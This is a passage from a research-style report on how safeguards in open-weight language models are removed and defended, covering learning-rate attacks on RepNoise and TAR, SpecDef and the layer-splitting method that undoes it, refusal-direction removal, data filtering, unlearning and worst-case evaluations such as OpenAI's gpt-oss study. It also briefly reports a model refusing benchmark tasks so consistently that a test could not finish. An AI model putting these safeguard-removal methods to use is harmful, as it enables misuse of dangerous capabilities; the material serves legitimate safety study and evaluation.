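| Model | Lowest learning rate | 5 times higher | 10 times higher | 30 times higher |
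|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 93 | 30 | 20 | 10 |
| RepNoise | not reached in 510 | 40 | 30 | 33 |
| TAR | not reached in 510 | 126 | 66 | 66 |

At the lowest rate, both defences appear to work. A modest increase in the rate defeats RepNoise almost at once and TAR in about 126 steps, roughly four times as many as the undefended model needed. The comparison slightly favours the defences, because the undefended model started at 48% and the others at about 30%. The version of TAR used here also differs from the one its designers tested. Still, an evaluator who had tried only the lowest rate would have wrongly concluded that both methods work.

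### Curvature and the speed of training

Rosati and colleagues also asked whether any defence that works by slowing training could be secure. Their answer depends on curvature, which measures how quickly the slope of the loss changes as the weights change.

High curvature in one direction slows progress in all the others. Suppose a model has two weights and the loss

$$\ell(u,v)=\tfrac12\left(Lu^2+v^2\right).$$

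A step with learning rate $\eta$ multiplies $u$ by $1-\eta L$ and $v$ by $1-\eta$. If $\eta$ is larger than $2/L$, each step overshoots by more than the last and $u$ grows without limit. The learning rate must therefore stay small, even though $v$ would still shrink with much larger steps. With $\eta=1/L$, halving $v$ takes 7 steps when $L=10$ and about 6,900 when $L=10{,}000$.

The same dependence appears in general results about training. For smooth, bowl-shaped losses, the best possible method that uses only gradients is guaranteed to come within $\epsilon$ of the lowest loss after about

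$$\sqrt{\frac{2L\,D^2}{\epsilon}}$$

steps, where $L$ bounds the curvature and $D$ is the distance from the starting weights to the best ones. Raising $L$ a hundredfold multiplies this number by ten.

A developer can raise the curvature without changing what the model does. Take a single weight that computes $y=wx$, and replace it with two:

$$y=c\,w'x,\qquad w'=mw,\qquad c=\frac1m.$$

The output is the same because the multiplier $m$ cancels. But for a squared-error loss, the curvature with respect to $c$ is $(mwx)^2$. With $w=x=1$ and $m=1{,}000$, this is a million, compared with 1 for the original weight. Any learning rate small enough to train $c$ stably will barely change $w'$.

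Rosati and colleagues built a defence called SpecDef on this principle. A weight matrix's singular values are the amounts by which it stretches its inputs along different axes. SpecDef scales up the largest singular values in a few layers and inserts an extra layer after each to reverse the scaling. Applying it to ten layers of a 20-billion-parameter model took under 15 seconds. In a separate test, scores on standard benchmarks changed by about a point at most.

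SpecDef stopped ordinary training effectively. With a multiplier of 10,000, attempts to restore the suppressed biology knowledge in Llama 3.1 8B broke down at every learning rate tested, usually within a dozen steps. Removing refusals by fine-tuning was harder to prevent, and some attempts survived until the multiplier reached a million. Optimisers that account for curvature did not get round the defence either.

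SpecDef blocks all training, including harmless training by legitimate users. Many businesses choose open weights because they can adapt them, so a developer who applied SpecDef would give up one of the main reasons to release the weights.

### Undoing the slowdown

An attacker who understands SpecDef can multiply the paired layers back together. A developer might try to disguise the pairs, but Rosati and colleagues prove that an attacker has a more general remedy. If the largest singular value in any of the model's $n$ layers is $M$, the attacker can bring it down to

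$$M^{1/k}$$

by adding at most $(k-1)n$ linear layers. The method is to split each large factor into several moderate ones, much as 1,000,000 can be written as 100 × 100 × 100. The model's outputs stay the same, and training becomes possible again.

The cost grows linearly with $k$, but $k$ grows only with the logarithm of the developer's multiplier. To bring every singular value down to some tolerable level $s$, the attacker needs

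$$k\ge\frac{\log M}{\log s}.$$

With $s=100$, a multiplier of a million requires three layers in place of one, and a multiplier of a trillion requires six. The developer can square the multiplier with almost no effort, but the attacker then needs only twice as many layers.

Experiments broadly agreed with the formula. When SpecDef had altered one layer of Llama 3.1 8B, one extra layer restored training at a multiplier of 100,000, two at a million and three at a billion. When it had altered every layer of a small model with 360 million parameters, the attacker had to make the model about four times larger at a multiplier of 100,000, six times at a million and ten times at ten million. The required size grew faster than the formula suggests for a fixed $s$, probably because moderately large values in many layers compound. Having to make a trillion-parameter model ten times larger would be a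 serious obstacle for an individual, but not for a government or a large company.

The theorem strictly covers defences, such as SpecDef, that leave a model's outputs unchanged and slow training by raising curvature. It assumes that inputs are bounded and that the fixed parts of the network do not amplify signals much. Under these conditions, a developer can raise curvature without limit only through the weight matrices.

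Rosati and colleagues extend the conclusion to any defence that works by making harmful training take longer. They cite earlier results, rather than the same proof, to rule out the two other ways of slowing training: starting further from the harmful solution and trapping the attacker in a bad one. TAR changes what the model does as well as how fast it trains, so the evidence against it is mainly experimental. SEAM depends more on where the harmful gradient leads than on how quickly training proceeds, and the theorem does not settle whether a better version could work. It also does not settle whether filtering dangerous material out of the training data would help, since filtering changes what the model knows.

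The theorem does not cover direction removal, which involves no training and so has no learning rate to restrict. SpecDef would not hinder it at all, because the inserted layers restore the original activations and leave the refusal direction where it was. An attacker could estimate that direction in the usual way, and a direction taken from another model would work just as well as before. A developer who wanted protection against both retraining and direction removal would have to add something like ART or INSEP, and even TAR and ART combined let through 67% of harmful requests after direction removal.

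## Leaving dangerous knowledge out of the model

Removing a refusal direction, whether the model's own or one borrowed from another model, makes a model willing to answer but doesn't teach it the answer. The same is true of fine-tuning on a few hundred examples of compliance. If the developer kept the relevant knowledge out of the training data, the attacker ends up with a willing model that gets things wrong. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, made a model like this by filtering medical text out of its pretraining data. After they trained it to chat, one of its replies to a health question began "Bone cysts are a type of bacteria". An attacker could still teach such a model the missing facts, but would need suitable data and more training, and a transferred direction wouldn't reduce that work.

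### Filtering 400 million documents

In the most thorough test of this idea on open-weight language models, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch on 550 billion tokens each. They tried to keep out biology that overlaps with work on biological weapons, using fairly harmless facts as a proxy for dangerous ones. Their filter had two stages:

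1. A language model extracted technical terms from 15,231 relevant papers, which produced a blocklist of 6,178 terms. A program then searched about 410 million documents for them. Nearly 92% contained fewer than two of the terms and went straight into the training set.
2. A small classifier, trained on about 198,000 labelled documents, read the rest and rejected those it scored above a threshold.

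The "strong" filter skipped the classifier and dropped every document with two or more blocked terms. This removed 8.4% of the documents in the main phase of training and 9.4% in a shorter final phase that used more scientific text. The "weak" filter did the same in the main phase but used the classifier in the final phase, where it removed 5.0%. On a test set, the blocklist alone caught 98% of the relevant documents, but 56% of the documents it flagged were irrelevant. Using both the blocklist and the classifier throughout would have added less than 1% to the computation needed for training.

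The team measured what the models had learned with WMDP-Bio, a multiple-choice test. Always picking the longest answer scores 46% on it. They dropped 405 questions that three other models could answer without seeing the question. In a harder version, the model rated each answer without seeing the others. The table gives the percentage of correct answers. Guessing would score 25% on both biology tests.

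| Test | No filter | Strong filter | Weak filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biology, multiple choice | 43.0 | 35.4 | 34.0 |
| Biology, answers rated separately | 36.3 | 24.4 | 26.8 |
| MMLU (general knowledge) | 44.9 | 43.2 | 44.8 |
| Average of four general tests | 56.1 | 55.5 | 57.9 |

Filtering barely reduced general ability. It brought the score on the harder biology test down to about chance, but on multiple choice the filtered models kept at least half of the unfiltered model's margin over guessing. The team stopped training the unfiltered model once it passed 50% on the full biology test, and it was weaker than other open models of its size. A stronger model would have had more biology knowledge to lose, and possibly more ways to learn what the filter missed.

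### Ten thousand steps, or 126

O'Brien and colleagues then tried to teach the filtered models the missing biology by fine-tuning them on 24,453 papers for up to 10,000 steps, or 305 million tokens. They reported that the filtered models were more than ten times as resistant to this as models protected after training. Fine-tuning on ordinary Wikipedia text quickly undid circuit breakers but did not give the filtered models the missing knowledge.

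They also attacked the activations directly, which was their closest test to direction removal. They optimised a disturbance that made a model answer 32 questions correctly, then applied it to other questions. This worked surprisingly well on multiple choice but not when the model rated each answer separately, so the disturbance may have improved the model's guessing without giving it any knowledge of biology.

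The strong-filter model did much worse in an outside test by Rosati and colleagues, who compared learning rates. At the highest rate, it passed 60% on WMDP-Bio after about 126 steps, only about twice as many as the best of nine models protected after training, which took between 20 and 66. Some of this speed probably came from learning how to take the test, because the undefended Llama model passed 60% in only ten steps, too few to teach it much biology.

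The computing cost of such an attack is small. Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026), in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, estimate that one of O'Brien and colleagues' fine-tuning runs would cost about $50 if the attacker already had suitable data. O'Brien and colleagues expect data to be the bottleneck, and note that creating the WMDP datasets and tests cost more than $200,000. That figure may overstate the obstacle, since an attacker doesn't need to write a test and the papers in the datasets came from a public database. But actually dangerous material could be much harder to collect than a harmless proxy.

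### Supplying the answer in the prompt

A filtered model can still use information that someone gives it. O'Brien and colleagues had a language model write 1,000 biology questions from the abstracts of papers, choosing questions that a non-expert could answer only with the abstract. When the prompt included the abstract, filtered and unfiltered models both did well.

Circuit breakers helped when the prompt contained the answer, because the model often failed to use it. Combining them with filtering protected better than either alone against disturbed activations and against prompts containing worked examples. But no combination withstood an attacker who fine-tuned the model and then supplied the abstract.

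How much this matters depends on what the attacker lacks. O'Brien and colleagues argue that if a search tool can find the information, a person could find it without the model. That argument is less reassuring when the attacker is a novice who has the right papers but can't follow them, because language models are good at explaining difficult texts.

The team also trained models on false biology, hoping to make the true version harder to learn. This gave no clear benefit over filtering, and it raised scores on several tests where the team wanted to lower them.

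### Unlearning and relearning

Unlearning is meant to remove knowledge from a model that has already learned it. RMU, a common method, trains the model so that its activations for the unwanted subject move towards a random vector while those for other text stay about the same. An attacker can reverse this with a relearning attack, which fine-tunes the model on text about the subject. In Rosati and colleagues' test, all nine models whose safeguards failed within 66 steps had been through unlearning or a similar treatment.

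Unlearning may be easy to undo partly because it mostly changes the directions along which activations vary most. *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026) argues that these are the easiest changes to undo, and proposes limiting unlearning to the less prominent directions. Newer methods still have this problem. *BLADE* (2026) reports that its method deteriorated after a single pass of fine-tuning on the forgotten material.

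Filtering withstood retraining better than RMU in a direct comparison by Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*. They trained small models on Wikipedia and counted the tokens of biology text needed to bring each one back to the level of an unfiltered model. The model treated with RMU needed 13 million tokens, and the one trained without the biology articles needed 85 million. Leaving out medicine, chemistry and environmental science as well removed much more knowledge but raised this only to 92 million.

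A developer can also suppress a subject during training. In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) filtered out medical documents, then used some of them once every 50 steps to push the model away from predicting medical text. Their largest model, with about a billion parameters, needed 2.09 million tokens of medical text to catch up with an unfiltered one. It needed 0.10 million with filtering alone and 0.15 million with filtering followed by RMU.

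A twentyfold improvement is impressive, but 2.09 million tokens is only about 0.01% of the model's pretraining data. Glarou and Jaggi's filtered model also recovered with less than a hundredth of the text that Shilov and colleagues needed. The two teams used different subjects, training data and tests, so their token counts are weak evidence of how long a filter would last in a commercial model. The comparisons within each study are more informative.

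### Does filtering work better in larger models?

Filtering the training data seems to keep dangerous knowledge out of a model before any attack. Rathi and Radford removed individual medical words and phrases from the training data of models with up to 1.8 billion parameters. At the largest size, an unfiltered model needed only about 1/7,000 of the training compute to predict medical text as well as the filtered one. When they removed whole documents instead, it needed about 1/30. Both kinds of filtering had a larger effect on larger models.

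In *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026) found the same trend in models of 50 million to 5 billion parameters trained without material on cybersecurity, nuclear physics and specialised code. They suggest that small models improve on any subject mostly by learning language in general, which filtering doesn't affect, and that larger models go on to learn the subject's details, which they can't do if that material has been filtered out.

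Results differ on whether larger models are more resistant to relearning what was filtered out. In Glarou and Jaggi's experiments, the amount of text needed to undo plain filtering fell slightly as models grew, from 0.13 million tokens at 113 million parameters to 0.10 million at a billion. Maiwald and colleagues removed viral proteins from the training data of protein models, which learn from protein sequences instead of text, and found that the cost of relearning rose with model size. Even so, restoring their largest model's ability to predict viral sequences cost $47 to $79 in computing.

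All the language models in these 2026 studies were smaller than the 6.9-billion-parameter models in *Deep Ignorance*. Kimi K3 is about 400 times as large as the *Deep Ignorance* models, and it is unknown whether the trends continue to that size.

### Blocking a capability in advance

Filtering limits what a model knows at release but does nothing to stop it learning later. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Preemptive LLM Unlearning Against Forbidden Capability Acquisition via Gradient Sealing*, propose making a model resist learning a chosen subject, whether or not it has met that subject before. Their method works on gates, the units that control how much signal passes through part of a layer:

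1. Fine-tune a disposable copy of the model on a sample of the forbidden material.
2. Find the gates whose inputs rose most as the copy learned.
3. Return to the original model and train it so that forbidden material gives those gates strongly negative inputs, while other text gets much the same treatment as before.

A gate with input $u$ computes $\phi(u)=u\,\sigma(u)$, and the gradient that reaches its weights is proportional to the slope $\phi'(u)$. The slope is 0.5 at $u=0$ but only about −0.0004 at $u=-10$, so fine-tuning would barely change the weights of a gate pushed that far. The sealing was much weaker in the model Li and colleagues examined, where the average size of the slope in the selected gates fell by about 24% on forbidden material and by 11% on text they wanted to preserve.

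One experiment tested whether models could learn facts about invented authors who were new to them. In a 1-billion-parameter Llama model, the defence lowered the attacker's best score for extracting those facts from 50 to 28 out of 100, counting only attacks that left the model useful. The best rival method lowered it to 31. In a 9-billion-parameter Qwen model, the defence made almost no difference (98.4 against 98.5) when the attacker and the defender had different facts about the same authors, which is the realistic case.

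Results on dangerous biology looked better. After 125 steps of fine-tuning, the protected model scored 34% and the unprotected one 65%. But a model treated with RMU scored 35% in the same test, and Rosati and colleagues had broken RMU on another model in about 40 steps at a slightly higher learning rate. An attack that RMU withstands is probably too weak to show whether the new method is better. The main tests also didn't include an attacker who edits the gates directly, which could reopen them with little effort.

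### Knowledge that does not separate

Filtering suits facts that appear in a small, recognisable set of documents. O'Brien and colleagues contrast these facts with tendencies like toxicity or compliance with harmful requests, which don't depend on precise knowledge. In earlier studies, models trained on data filtered to remove toxic and harmful content were sometimes easier to jailbreak. Filtering out biology therefore doesn't protect refusal itself, but it needn't interfere with refusal training. When Rathi and Radford trained their models to refuse medical questions, the one whose earlier training data excluded medical words refused about twice as often as the unfiltered one.

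Cybersecurity is a harder case than biology, because a model that can find and fix a bug already has much of the skill needed to exploit it. A filter could remove tutorials on breaking into computers, but removing everything that teaches a model to read code closely would make it a bad programmer. Roland and colleagues did remove cybersecurity, but their material consisted of research papers, and they tested how well the models predicted such text, not whether the models could break into computers. They acknowledge that perhaps no method can separate capabilities that overlap heavily.

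Models can also learn dangerous knowledge from text that the filter misses. Rathi and Radford recall that GPT-2 picked up some French from phrases scattered through English documents. When Roland and colleagues left half of their training data unlabelled, filtering lost much of its effect. They had more success training the model to store its knowledge of each sensitive subject in a separate, removable module, because knowledge from unlabelled documents on that subject tended to end up there too. A developer could delete the modules before releasing the weights and keep the complete model for trusted users.

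A more capable model might also infer the information that was filtered out from the training data that remains. These experiments provide little evidence about that, because they mostly measured recall and text prediction in small models. A model with a search tool could look up the missing information more easily than it could infer it.

The developer also has to choose what to leave out before training starts, but dangerous abilities can come as a surprise. Z.ai discovered GLM-5.3's skill with software vulnerabilities only after training the model, when filtering would have meant training it again. Filtering one model's training data also achieves little if people can download an equally capable unfiltered model.

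### Developers who filter

Some developers of open models filter their training data. Maiwald and colleagues list Meta's Llama 3 and Google's Gemma among the models with some form of filtering. They also give two clearer examples from biology: ESM3-open, a protein model trained without a large set of viral proteins, and Evo 2, a DNA model trained without the genomes of viruses that infect plants, animals and other complex organisms.

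Language model developers have been much vaguer. O'Brien and colleagues found that none of those who mentioned filtering harmful content had said precisely what they removed, how much, or how they checked that the filtering worked. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) is a little more specific. The developer removed personal data and sexual and other unsuitable content, but left filters for individual harms to future work.

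More disclosure would also help with the objection in *Position* (2026) that the same techniques can remove historical events or political viewpoints. A government could require such a filter as easily as a safety team could choose one, and users might not notice what was missing.

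## Testing a model as if its safeguards were gone

A refusal rate cannot show whether a model lacks dangerous knowledge or has it and declines to share it. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) reports how OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b scored on open-ended questions about biological threats. The safety-trained model scored about 0% because it always refused. Human experts scored roughly 20%. After OpenAI trained the model to stop refusing and to get better at biology, it scored above the experts. An ordinary user would see only refusals, but someone with the weights could get much closer to the later score. Worst-case testing therefore means removing the safeguards before measuring what the model can do.

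### Why the gap grows with model size

Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues (2025), in *The Safety Gap Toolkit*, put a number on this difference. They estimate a model's effective dangerous capability as

$$\text{accuracy}\times\text{compliance}.$$

Accuracy is the share of correct answers to harmless multiple-choice questions that stand in for dangerous knowledge, and compliance is the share of harmful requests the model answers. The safety gap is how much the product of accuracy and compliance rises when someone removes the safeguards.

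The measurements covered Llama 3 models with 1 to 405 billion parameters and Qwen 2.5 models with 0.5 to 72 billion. The original Llama models typically complied with fewer than 5% of harmful biology requests, while versions without safeguards complied with up to 95%. Removing the safeguards hardly changed accuracy, which fits the earlier evidence that refusal training leaves knowledge in place. Accuracy rose with model size, from about 55% in the smallest Llama model to 85% in the largest.

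Suppose two models with those accuracies both comply with 4% of harmful requests. Their scores are 0.02 and 0.03. If both comply with 95% once their safeguards are gone, the scores rise to 0.52 and 0.81. A developer who tested only the safeguarded versions would see almost no increase in risk with size.

The true gap may grow faster than this. A model that knew nothing would get a quarter of the questions right by guessing. If we correct for guessing, the smaller model knows about 40% of the material and the larger one 80%. However, the formula assumes that a model is as accurate on dangerous questions as on harmless ones, and Dombrowski and colleagues acknowledge that the formula could overstate the danger if this is wrong. They also studied only two model families, neither of which had safeguards designed to resist tampering.

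The removal method affected how well the models answered questions. Fine-tuned models' answers to harmless trivia questions typically scored 10 to 30 percentage points lower than the originals', although their multiple-choice scores barely changed. Direction removal left the quality of the answers almost unchanged. An evaluator who used only fine-tuning could therefore underestimate how capable an attacker's model would be, and one who used only multiple-choice questions might not notice the damage from fine-tuning.

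### OpenAI's study before the gpt-oss release

Before releasing gpt-oss in August 2025, OpenAI asked whether an attacker could fine-tune the larger model to reach "High" capability in biology and chemistry or in cybersecurity. It also asked whether the release would significantly advance the biological capabilities of open models. In biology, High means a model gives novices meaningful help creating known biological threats.

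Wallace and colleagues assumed an attacker with technical expertise, strong training infrastructure and a computing budget in the millions of dollars, but without the means to build such a model from scratch. They then did what this attacker might do, using OpenAI's own reinforcement learning methods:

- To remove refusals, they rewarded the model for complying with unsafe requests. Refusals fell to nearly zero, and general abilities held up.
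- To improve its biology, they trained it with a web browser on a mixture of public and internal questions. They also had it look for errors that another model had planted in laboratory protocols.
- To improve its hacking, they trained it on 264 capture-the-flag challenges, which are security puzzles with a hidden string as the prize.

The biology training improved the model's results, partly because the model no longer refused. On OpenAI's four internal tests, it scored one point higher on one test than a version of the closed model o3 without refusals, and lower on the other three. On four tests from the non-profit SecureBio, it did about as well as o3 on average, and 3 to 5 points better than the open model DeepSeek R1 with browsing. It was still worse than human experts at finding errors in protocols.

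The cybersecurity training had little effect. The original model had never refused these tasks, so there were no refusals to remove, and its score on professional-level challenges rose by less than the margin of error. No model completed any of the simulated network attacks without hints. Most failures came from weak general skills, such as managing time and using tools. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group concluded that even the fine-tuned model had not reached High capability in either area, and the company released the weights.

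The team compared the maliciously trained gpt-oss with DeepSeek R1, Kimi K2 and Qwen 3 Thinking, which were not given the same training. The comparison therefore understates what those three models could do, which strengthens the claim that gpt-oss added little to what was already available. The claim that gpt-oss was below High is less certain, because it depends on how close the training came to the worst case. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that their datasets were small and their tools simple, and that an attacker might gain more by training the model on the documents OpenAI had filtered out. They also warn that a series of releases, each slightly more capable than the last, could eventually reach a dangerous level.

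The study is also weak evidence about how well filtering works. OpenAI had removed some hazardous text from gpt-oss's training data and roughly halved several biology datasets, yet gpt-oss did about as well in biology as o4-mini, a closed model of similar general ability whose biology data OpenAI had not cut in this way. But halving a dataset leaves a model far more to learn from than the filters in *Deep Ignorance* did.

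### Outside criticism of the gpt-oss study

METR (2025), an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, reviewed a draft of the methods and made 17 recommendations. OpenAI adopted nine, including a suggestion that led to the training on faulty protocols. METR could propose only changes that OpenAI could make within 14 business days, and it did not judge whether OpenAI should release the weights. It also worked under a nondisclosure agreement and removed one reference to an earlier draft at OpenAI's request, though it says its conclusions did not change.

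METR's main remaining objection was that OpenAI had not published clear criteria for High capability. OpenAI replied that it had set internal thresholds for biology and chemistry in advance, but did not share them or the reasoning behind them. Outsiders can therefore see that the fine-tuned gpt-oss was roughly as capable as o3, but not how close either model was to the threshold. CTC at West Point, a terrorism research centre at the US military academy, similarly complains that developers across the industry measure safety privately, against their own standards, and need not publish the results.

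METR also notes that the threat model leaves out better-resourced actors. A biology start-up, for example, might retrain the model extensively for legitimate purposes and then publish the new weights.

### Tampering as an estimate of hidden capability

Let $M_a$ be the model after attack $a$, and let $c$ measure its dangerous capability. An evaluator who tries a set of attacks $A$ can report

$$\widehat W=\max_{a\in A} c(M_a).$$

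The true worst case can be higher than the estimate, because an attacker may know a method outside $A$, but it cannot be lower. Adding another kind of attack to $A$ either raises the estimate or leaves it unchanged.

*Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities* (Che, Casper and colleagues, 2025) compared how well five input attacks and six tampering attacks could recover biological knowledge that various unlearning methods had suppressed in 65 versions of Llama 3 8B. The table shows the accuracy of the best version from some of the methods on WMDP-Bio, where guessing would score 25%.

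| Unlearning method | Before attack | Best input attack | Best tampering attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70% | 75% | 71% |
| RMU | 26% | 34% | 57% |
| Circuit breakers | 26% | 28% | 66% |
| ELM | 24% | 38% | 71% |
| TAR | 28% | 29% | 36% |

An evaluator who tried only input attacks would have concluded that circuit breakers had removed nearly all the knowledge, but tampering recovered most of it. TAR held up best, but the model's writing was often not fluent.

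The better of two kinds of fine-tuning matched or beat the best input attack on 64 of the 65 models. AISI also contributed a private input attack that most of the team had never seen, and fine-tuning did at least as well as that attack on 60 models. Tampering can therefore give a cautious estimate of what new jailbreaks might achieve, which makes it useful for closed models too. The fine-tuning also took little compute, at most 16 training steps per attack.

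*Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, by the Chinese developer Z.ai and the safety organisation Concordia AI, says that such simulations provide tighter upper bounds on worst-case behaviour. This is true only in a loose sense, because although fine-tuning usually outperformed the input attacks in these experiments, a better tampering attack may exist. All the models also came from a single original, and the six tampering attacks did not include direction removal. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* says that it is still unclear how to estimate worst-case behaviour rigorously under realistic tampering.

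### Evaluations in 2026

Government evaluators mostly left refusal training in place when they tested open models in 2026. For its capability tests of GLM-5.2, CAISI switched off the external safeguards on closed US models, but it did not test any model with its built-in refusals removed. AISI said that safeguards barely impeded its cyber tests, though it probably underestimated the open models slightly because it made no special effort to get their best performance.

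Removing refusals would probably have changed the cyber results little, because the models refused few of the tasks. For biology, by contrast, CAISI measured how often GLM-5.2 answered sensitive questions and in how much detail, but not whether the answers were correct. Its figures therefore don't measure the model's biological knowledge or how much information it would give without its safeguards.

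Refusals can also make it impossible to compare models. The Next Web reported that when SaferAI tested several models on cyber and biology tasks, Claude Opus 4.7 refused so consistently that SaferAI could not finish the cyber benchmark. A fair comparison of capabilities requires removing the safeguards from every model being compared.

A few evaluations did include models with their safeguards removed. The clearest case is Fasano and colleagues' version of GLM-5.3, described earlier. AISI also tested 14 language models on long tasks that imitate how real fraud unfolds. According to MLex's summary, *UK testing finds text-based AI models offer little help for fraud, cybercrime* (2026), "uncensored" open models posed a higher risk than closed models with safeguards, but text-based models offered little practical help overall. That limits how much risk removing refusals can add.

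### How far open models trail closed ones

If open models are well behind closed ones, defenders have time to prepare before an ability becomes available without safeguards. AISI and CAISI have measured this lag mainly in cybersecurity, by matching an open model to a closed one of similar ability and comparing their release dates. The most recent comparison is in AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026).

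| Open model | Closed model with similar results | Tests | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | Claude Opus 4.5 | AISI, short cyber tasks | 5 months |
| GLM-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.6 | AISI, short cyber tasks | 4 months |
| GLM-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.5 | AISI, simulated networks | under 7 months |
| GLM-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.6 | CAISI, combined cyber tests | about 4 months |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | Claude Mythos 5 | AISI, new simulated networks | about 4 months |

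The lag was 6 to 10 months through most of 2025. For Kimi K3.1 Pro, it is about five months if measured to the release of the weights in November 2026 rather than to the model's first release in October.

Open models can improve rapidly while remaining a steady distance behind closed ones. In July, the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found Kimi K3 well behind the best closed models. In a simulated attack on a company network, it completed 17 of 32 steps on average, compared with 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the most capable US models, though it finished the whole attack in one of ten attempts. It achieved the most serious kind of software exploit in none of 41 tasks, while the strongest models did so in 20 on average. By December, its successor was matching Claude Mythos 5 on three new networks with stronger defences, although neither completed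 the hardest one.

These tests are easier than real attacks in some ways. The network in the July test had no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, and its designers had deliberately included a path to the goal. Irregular's *Assessing GLM-5.2 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* reports that in a suite of longer attack scenarios, GLM-5.2 often completed the early stages but solved none of the challenges.

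There is less evidence about biology. SaferAI found GLM-5.2 only a few months behind GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 on both cyber and biology tasks. AISI cautions against applying its cyber figures to other fields. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* uses external data to estimate an overall lag of four to eight months. However, general ability may not reflect the skills that matter for biological weapons.

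The lag also measures what the models can do, not what an attacker can get from them. CAISI tested the closed models without the external safeguards that the public encounters. An open model that is four months behind, with its safeguards removed, may be more useful to a criminal than a stronger closed model whose safeguards block the request.

### What a release test should contain

No source sets out a release test that takes transfer into account. The following list is an inference from the evidence, except where it cites a recommendation:

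1. **Direct removal.** The evaluator estimates the model's own refusal direction, tries many edits and keeps the most harmful one that leaves the model competent. Kuo and colleagues say that tests of safeguards should include attacks that need no training as well as fine-tuning.
2. **Fine-tuning.** The evaluator trains the model both to comply and to improve in the dangerous field, at several learning rates, since some defences fail only at higher ones. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* calls worst-case testing under adversarial fine-tuning a necessary step before release, and TamperBench supplies a common set of attacks.
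3. **Imported directions.** The evaluator removes refusal directions taken from earlier models of the same lineage, with a learned mapping where the coordinates differ.
4. **A capability check.** The evaluator measures knowledge, open-ended answers and performance on long tasks before and after each attack. Otherwise, a broken model might pass as a safe one.
5. **Repetition.** The framework recommends testing again after material changes to the model's training, architecture, tools or form of release. Better attacks are another reason to repeat the test, because the published weights stay the same while $A$ grows.

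Testing with imported directions matters mainly for hardened models. In Xie and colleagues' experiments, the safeguards of Llama 3 with circuit breakers held when the model's own estimated direction was removed, but often failed when the direction from before the hardening was used instead. A release test that used only the model's own direction would have made that defence look almost perfect.

The developer can run a stricter version of this test than most attackers could, because it has the private, unhardened checkpoint. If removing the direction found in that checkpoint does not restore the hardened model's compliance, a direction mapped from an older public model will probably fail too, though the evaluator should still test some mapped directions.

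Testers should assume a skilled attacker even if most users are not skilled. The framework distinguishes ordinary users, skilled developers, professional teams and actors with resources comparable to the model developer's, but ordinary users can download models whose safeguards a more skilled group has removed.

A developer whose model fails the test may be unable to fix it. *Selective Capability Removal in Open-Weight Models* (2026) describes a search for a way to remove a dangerous ability after an evaluation has found it. The method had to remove the ability, withstand fine-tuning and direction removal, and leave other skills intact. In experiments with harmless substitutes for dangerous abilities, none of the methods tested met all three requirements. Testing therefore has to begin while the developer can still change its plans, and the framework recommends estimating the safety gap before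 development begins.

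## Rules for releasing and hosting open weights

A developer that finds a dangerous ability it can't remove from a model has options besides publishing the weights immediately or never publishing them. It can host the model before releasing the weights, share it with vetted users, hold back only its strongest models, or make release depend on the results of worst-case testing. Because safeguards are easy to remove, the case for these options over immediate release is stronger, but only for models that would be dangerous without their refusals. Developers still mostly decide for themselves whether and how to release weights. The EU places duties on the most capable open models without forbidding their release, the US has no federal rule on published weights, and China has drafted export controls that would treat open releases leniently.

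### Between full release and none

Immediate release gives everyone the weights on the same day. A developer considering it should judge the model as if it had no refusal training, because an attacker with a few thousand dollars can remove the refusals even from a very large model. Many models would still easily qualify for immediate release, since they couldn't do much harm even if they answered every request. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) found that some of the ten most downloaded open text models were about 400 times as large as others, and argues against treating all open models alike.

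A developer can also host a model for a while before publishing its weights. Moonshot launched Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026 and uploaded the full weights on 27 July, as Cheung and Wang (2026) report in *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models*. While a model is only hosted, an attacker can try input attacks but can't estimate the model's refusal direction or fit a mapping to the model, because both require its activations. The developer can watch what people try to do with the model and can still call off the release, though eleven days is very little time to find a reason to do so. The hosting period is more valuable if the safeguards will be easy to remove once the weights are published. But any filter the developer improves during that period stops working once attackers can run the model without it.

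Z.ai delayed publishing GLM-5.3's weights and at first limited the model's most sensitive cybersecurity functions to selected partners and verified users, according to KrASIA's *Z.ai says GLM-5.3 nears Anthropic in cyber defense as coding gains accelerate*. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* contrasts these temporary restrictions with OpenAI's and Anthropic's indefinite requirement that organisations register to use their most capable hacking models.

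Z.ai released the weights on 25 August, three days before its own deadline of 28 August, according to a later account by Cornelißen. The commercial version without refusals therefore followed six days after the weights. Z.ai's partners had 11 days to look for vulnerabilities before everyone else could. This is useful to a company that can patch its software in that time, but much less useful to a hospital that takes months.

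A developer can give vetted users either the weights or access through its own servers. Sharing the weights is riskier, because a single leak can make them public. Meta gave its first LLaMA model only to approved researchers in February 2023, and the weights were circulating online about a week later. If each of 100 recipients has an independent 1% chance of leaking the weights in a year, the chance of at least one leak that year is 1 − 0.99^100, or about 63%.

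Anyone who obtains a leaked copy of the weights can quickly and easily remove the model's safeguards, so developers have more reason to vet users and less reason to send them the weights. A developer could instead let researchers read and edit activations on its own machines. The researchers would lose some privacy and independence, which matters if they are investigating the developer.

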